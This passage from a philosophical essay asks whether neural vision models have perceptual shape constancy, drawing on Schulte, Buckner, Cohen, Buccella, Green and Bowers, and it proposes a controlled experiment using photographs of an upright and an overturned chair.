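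The sceptic can answer that one of a long list of outlines, such as a circle, a wide ellipse or a narrow ellipse, was also present every time. A network that merely tied each kind of image to the same word would be responding to that list. Schulte excludes such lists by requiring that a state represent the most natural of its normal causes, and a plate is more natural than an assortment of outlines. Balthazar argues from the physics and chemistry of colour that this requirement still doesn't determine what a state represents.

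Even if Schulte's theory is right, a network's training limits what its states can represent. The images labelled "plate" in a classifier's training set all show plates, but some of those plates are oval, so under the theory the classifier has a state that represents plates but none that represents roundness. The case that VGGT represents shape is stronger, because it was trained to predict distances to surfaces.

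Burge would not accept this route to representation in any case. Adams and Maher explain that he rejects teleosemantics because a sensory state can fulfil its biological function without being accurate. Fast but inaccurate senses often help animals survive. Similarly, a network that identifies polar bears by the snow around them lowers its training loss, though it may represent the bears themselves poorly.

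Burge's own theory is also hard to apply to networks. *Origins of Objectivity* explains how perception of objects arises in sensory systems whose states already have the right causal and functional connections to the environment. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that the book does not explain how a physical system with no such states comes to have them. So anyone who uses Burge's criterion to argue that a network represents shape must separately argue that the network's internal values are states of the right kind.

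### Buckner on learning to ignore changes of view

Cameron Buckner's *Empiricism without Magic* (2018) considers how networks might learn to ignore irrelevant changes in an image. It starts from the old problem of abstraction, or how a mind that has met only particular triangles or chairs can form a general category of them. A chair seen from the front looks little like the same chair seen from behind or above. Computer-vision researchers call the factors that cause these differences, such as position, size and rotation, nuisance variables.

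One can think of every image as a point in a high-dimensional space, where images that look alike lie close together. Chairs seen from different angles are initially scattered, and the regions for different categories are tangled together like sheets of paper crumpled into a ball. Each layer of a CNN moves the points. Pooling passes on only the strongest response from a group of filters, so the next layer receives a signal that an edge is nearby, without its exact position or angle. Over many layers, the chairs move closer together until a simple boundary separates them from other objects. Buckner calls this process transformational abstraction.

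This account supports the idea that a network trained on varied images can learn something more general than a list of those images. The same nuisance variables affect many categories, so a network that has learned to cope with rotated chairs may also cope better with rotated tables. Buckner adds that the networks succeed partly because their environment has this regularity. A network can also tolerate nuisance variation without discarding information about it. Buckner cites an analysis by Hong and colleagues, who found that information about nuisance variables was most accessible in the deepest layers of such networks. A network that separated an object from its pose in this way would have one of the main components of constancy.

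However, Buckner's theory concerns how networks recognise categories. Buckner defines a representation as more abstract if it better tolerates the nuisance variation in a classification task. A network could meet this definition by relying on texture, since a chair's wood grain and upholstery change little when someone turns the chair around. Buckner points to CNNs that recognised chairs in complex photographs with 50% to 70% accuracy, but this accuracy does not show whether they relied on the chairs' shape. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that Buckner also does not claim that the networks learn human concepts.

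Buckner attributes the success of CNNs to the combination of depth, convolution and pooling, but vision transformers relate image patches through attention and can match or exceed CNNs on many of the same tests. If transformers perform a similar abstraction, they must do it through a different mechanism.

Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021) argue in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* that networks can label objects as well as people do while remaining "largely tethered to the sensory input". People divide a scene into individual objects, which they can attend to, follow and make predictions about. A network may output "chair" without identifying a particular chair or which parts of the image belong to it.

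### Likeness and difference between views

Robustness tests measure whether a model gives the same answer to different images, but constancy, as Cohen describes it, also preserves the difference between views. By that standard, a network that had exactly the same internal response to an upright chair and an overturned one would be a poor candidate for constancy. A better candidate would represent the two chairs as alike in shape but different in orientation.

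Cohen also describes models of colour constancy that compare two signals and check whether a change in lighting could explain the difference, without working out each surface's colour separately. If a shadow would account for the difference, the system can treat the two surfaces as alike. Such a system has to keep representing the lighting. VGGT may match objects across viewpoints in a similar way, since it compares two pictures and its confidence tends to be higher when they show the same object.

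Philosophers disagree about how much of an object's changing appearance people perceive. *Shape, Perspective, & What Is and Is Not Perceived* (2022) argues against the claim that people perceive an object's perspectival shape, such as the ellipse of a slanted plate, in addition to its real shape. It faults the design of the experiments behind that claim and the reasoning from them. If people do not perceive the ellipse, a network does not need to represent the ellipse as such to have humanlike constancy, though it would still need to take the slant into account in some way.

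Cohen concludes that nobody has yet given an adequate general definition of constancy, and that even one kind of constancy probably results from several mechanisms working together. Some of these may be more like perception and others more like memory or knowledge, so a model might have one part of human constancy and lack another. Sun and colleagues found that vision-language models' performance on shape constancy was clearly distinct from their performance on colour and size constancy, which suggests that the three should be judged separately.

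### Tracking relations instead of recovering properties

Buccella (2020), in *Perceptual constancy*, rejects a view of constancy that the sceptic and the defender often share. On this view, which Buccella calls traditional, the visual system starts from an ambiguous image, then estimates and discounts the effects of lighting, angle and other conditions to recover the object's own properties. Buccella objects that this view is too focused on vision and does not fully explain how constancy guides action.

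Buccella instead proposes that constancy is the capacity to track relations that stay the same, either within the scene or between the scene and the perceiver. For example, when someone walks towards a chair and a table, the images of both change, but the seat remains lower than the table top. The way the image changes over time carries information about such relations, and perceivers can often control that change by moving.

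An ImageNet classifier processes a single still image and cannot move to get another view. If constancy depends on variation over time, such a classifier has little opportunity for it, however robust its labels are. A robot that moved its camera around a chair would be a much better candidate for constancy. VGGT falls between the two because it relates several views but does not choose them.

On Buccella's view, a model also would not have to recover the exact shape of a plate, as long as it tracked the relations that mattered for its task. A camera system could keep an object centred in its picture without representing what the object is. Springle uses a similar example to question whether seeing must aim at accurate description rather than at guiding action.

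### Objects that bend

Buccella's view changes what a system must track, whereas Green extends constancy to objects that change shape. When a friend walks across a café, her elbows and knees bend, so both her real shape and its image on the retina change. Yet her structure seems to stay the same, an effect Green calls structure constancy.

This structure consists of the object's division into parts, the approximate shapes of those parts and the places where they join. People tend to see the boundaries between parts where the surface curves inwards most sharply. Rotating an arm at the shoulder doesn't change the structure, but attaching the arm at the hip does.

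Green cites an experiment by Barenholtz and Tarr with unfamiliar shapes. In one version of a shape, a part rotated about its joint with the rest. In another, it rotated by the same amount about its free end, which moved the joint. The two changes were about equal in low-level features, but only the first preserved the structure. Green takes this research as evidence that people extract the structure of novel shapes, so knowledge of how human bodies move cannot be the whole explanation.

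Researchers could give the same shapes to a network and measure which change alters its internal representation more. The animal anagrams instead test whether a network detects that parts have moved. Structure constancy requires a network to be sensitive to some rearrangements and tolerate others. A network could detect moved parts perfectly and still treat a reclining chair as a new object whenever someone lowered its back.

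Green also thinks structure constancy usually meets the strong reading of "as the same", which requires the perceiver to represent the structure as retained. An image classifier could meet only the weak reading.

### What scores reveal about mechanisms

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, argue that researchers have read far too much into networks' scores. They give the example of a digital clock, which predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly but works in an entirely different way. Similarly, a network could predict people's answers, or even their brain activity, without using the same features or processes.

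They give the example of Brain-Score, a collection of tests that rates how closely networks resemble the primate visual system. One of its datasets contains recordings from neurons in two macaques that viewed thousands of pictures of objects varying in size, position and orientation. Those recordings could show whether a network responds to a change in size similarly to a monkey's brain. But Brain-Score averages over all the pictures to produce one number. It also averages over the conditions in Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 study, although those conditions were designed to separate different effects.

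Bowers and colleagues want experiments that change one factor at a time to test a specific hypothesis. They call for severe tests, which a model would very probably fail if it were wrong in the relevant respect. The oval plate is a severe test of shape constancy, because a model that merely associates ellipses with round plates should get it wrong. The same model could still have a high average score on thousands of ordinary photographs, so that average is not a severe test.

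This criticism applies to the sceptic as well as the defender. Two networks with the same mechanism may score differently because they learned from different images, so we cannot identify the mechanism from a score that follows the training data. Some of the later evidence does come from controlled experiments. The animal anagrams rearrange the same pieces, and several studies retrained CLIP on different images without changing its architecture.

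Peters and Kriegeskorte had already suggested a less sweeping remedy. They also think that labelling objects is a poor measure of humanlike vision, but they propose turning cognitive psychology experiments into tasks that both reveal mechanisms and serve as benchmarks. Benchmarks could remain useful if they tested the right abilities separately.

The clock example also suggests a defence of networks. Bowers and colleagues mainly attack the claim that networks are good models of human vision. A digital clock is a poor model of a mechanical one, but it still tells the time. Cohen notes that goldfish and honeybees have colour constancy, though their brains are very different from ours. A network could likewise have constancy without working like a human brain. It would still have to take viewing conditions into account in some way, and an accuracy score alone cannot show that it does.

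### One chair under both readings

The two explanations of the three chair pictures make different claims about what happens inside the model:

| Picture | If the model relies on learned associations | If the model has shape constancy |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of an upright chair | Legs, wood grain and a nearby table are all associated with "chair" | It represents the angles and proportions of the seat, back and legs, and the direction from which the camera sees them |
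| Chair lying on its back | Training images of overturned chairs, or four thin legs, lead to "chair" | It represents the same angles and proportions as before, with a different orientation |
| Pencil sketch | The lines resemble those in training sketches with "chair" in their captions | It interprets the lines as the edges of a solid object and represents that object's shape |

The label is the same in every case, so the test has to measure something else. Suppose the back of the wooden chair leans at 100 degrees to the seat. Researchers could photograph it upright and overturned. They could then photograph a second chair, identical except that its back leans at 130 degrees, from an angle that makes its outline resemble the outline in one of the first two pictures. A model with good shape constancy should estimate about 100 degrees for both pictures of the first chair and about 130 for the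 second chair, and should report that the first chair has turned over. A model that relies on associations would probably label all three pictures "chair" but give similar angles for pictures with similar outlines.

The chairs should have an unusual design, so the model could not have learned their proportions from catalogues. Small errors, such as an estimate of 105 degrees for the overturned chair, would not be evidence against constancy.

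The sketch needs a separate test. If an artist drew the wooden chair in accurate perspective, researchers could compare the model's estimates of the back's angle from the drawing and from the photograph. Agreement would suggest that the model can interpret a drawing as a view of a solid object. Failure would not show that it lacks constancy for real chairs, because it might be unable to estimate depth from pencil lines. A model could therefore represent the shape of the overturned chair but recognise the sketch only by association.
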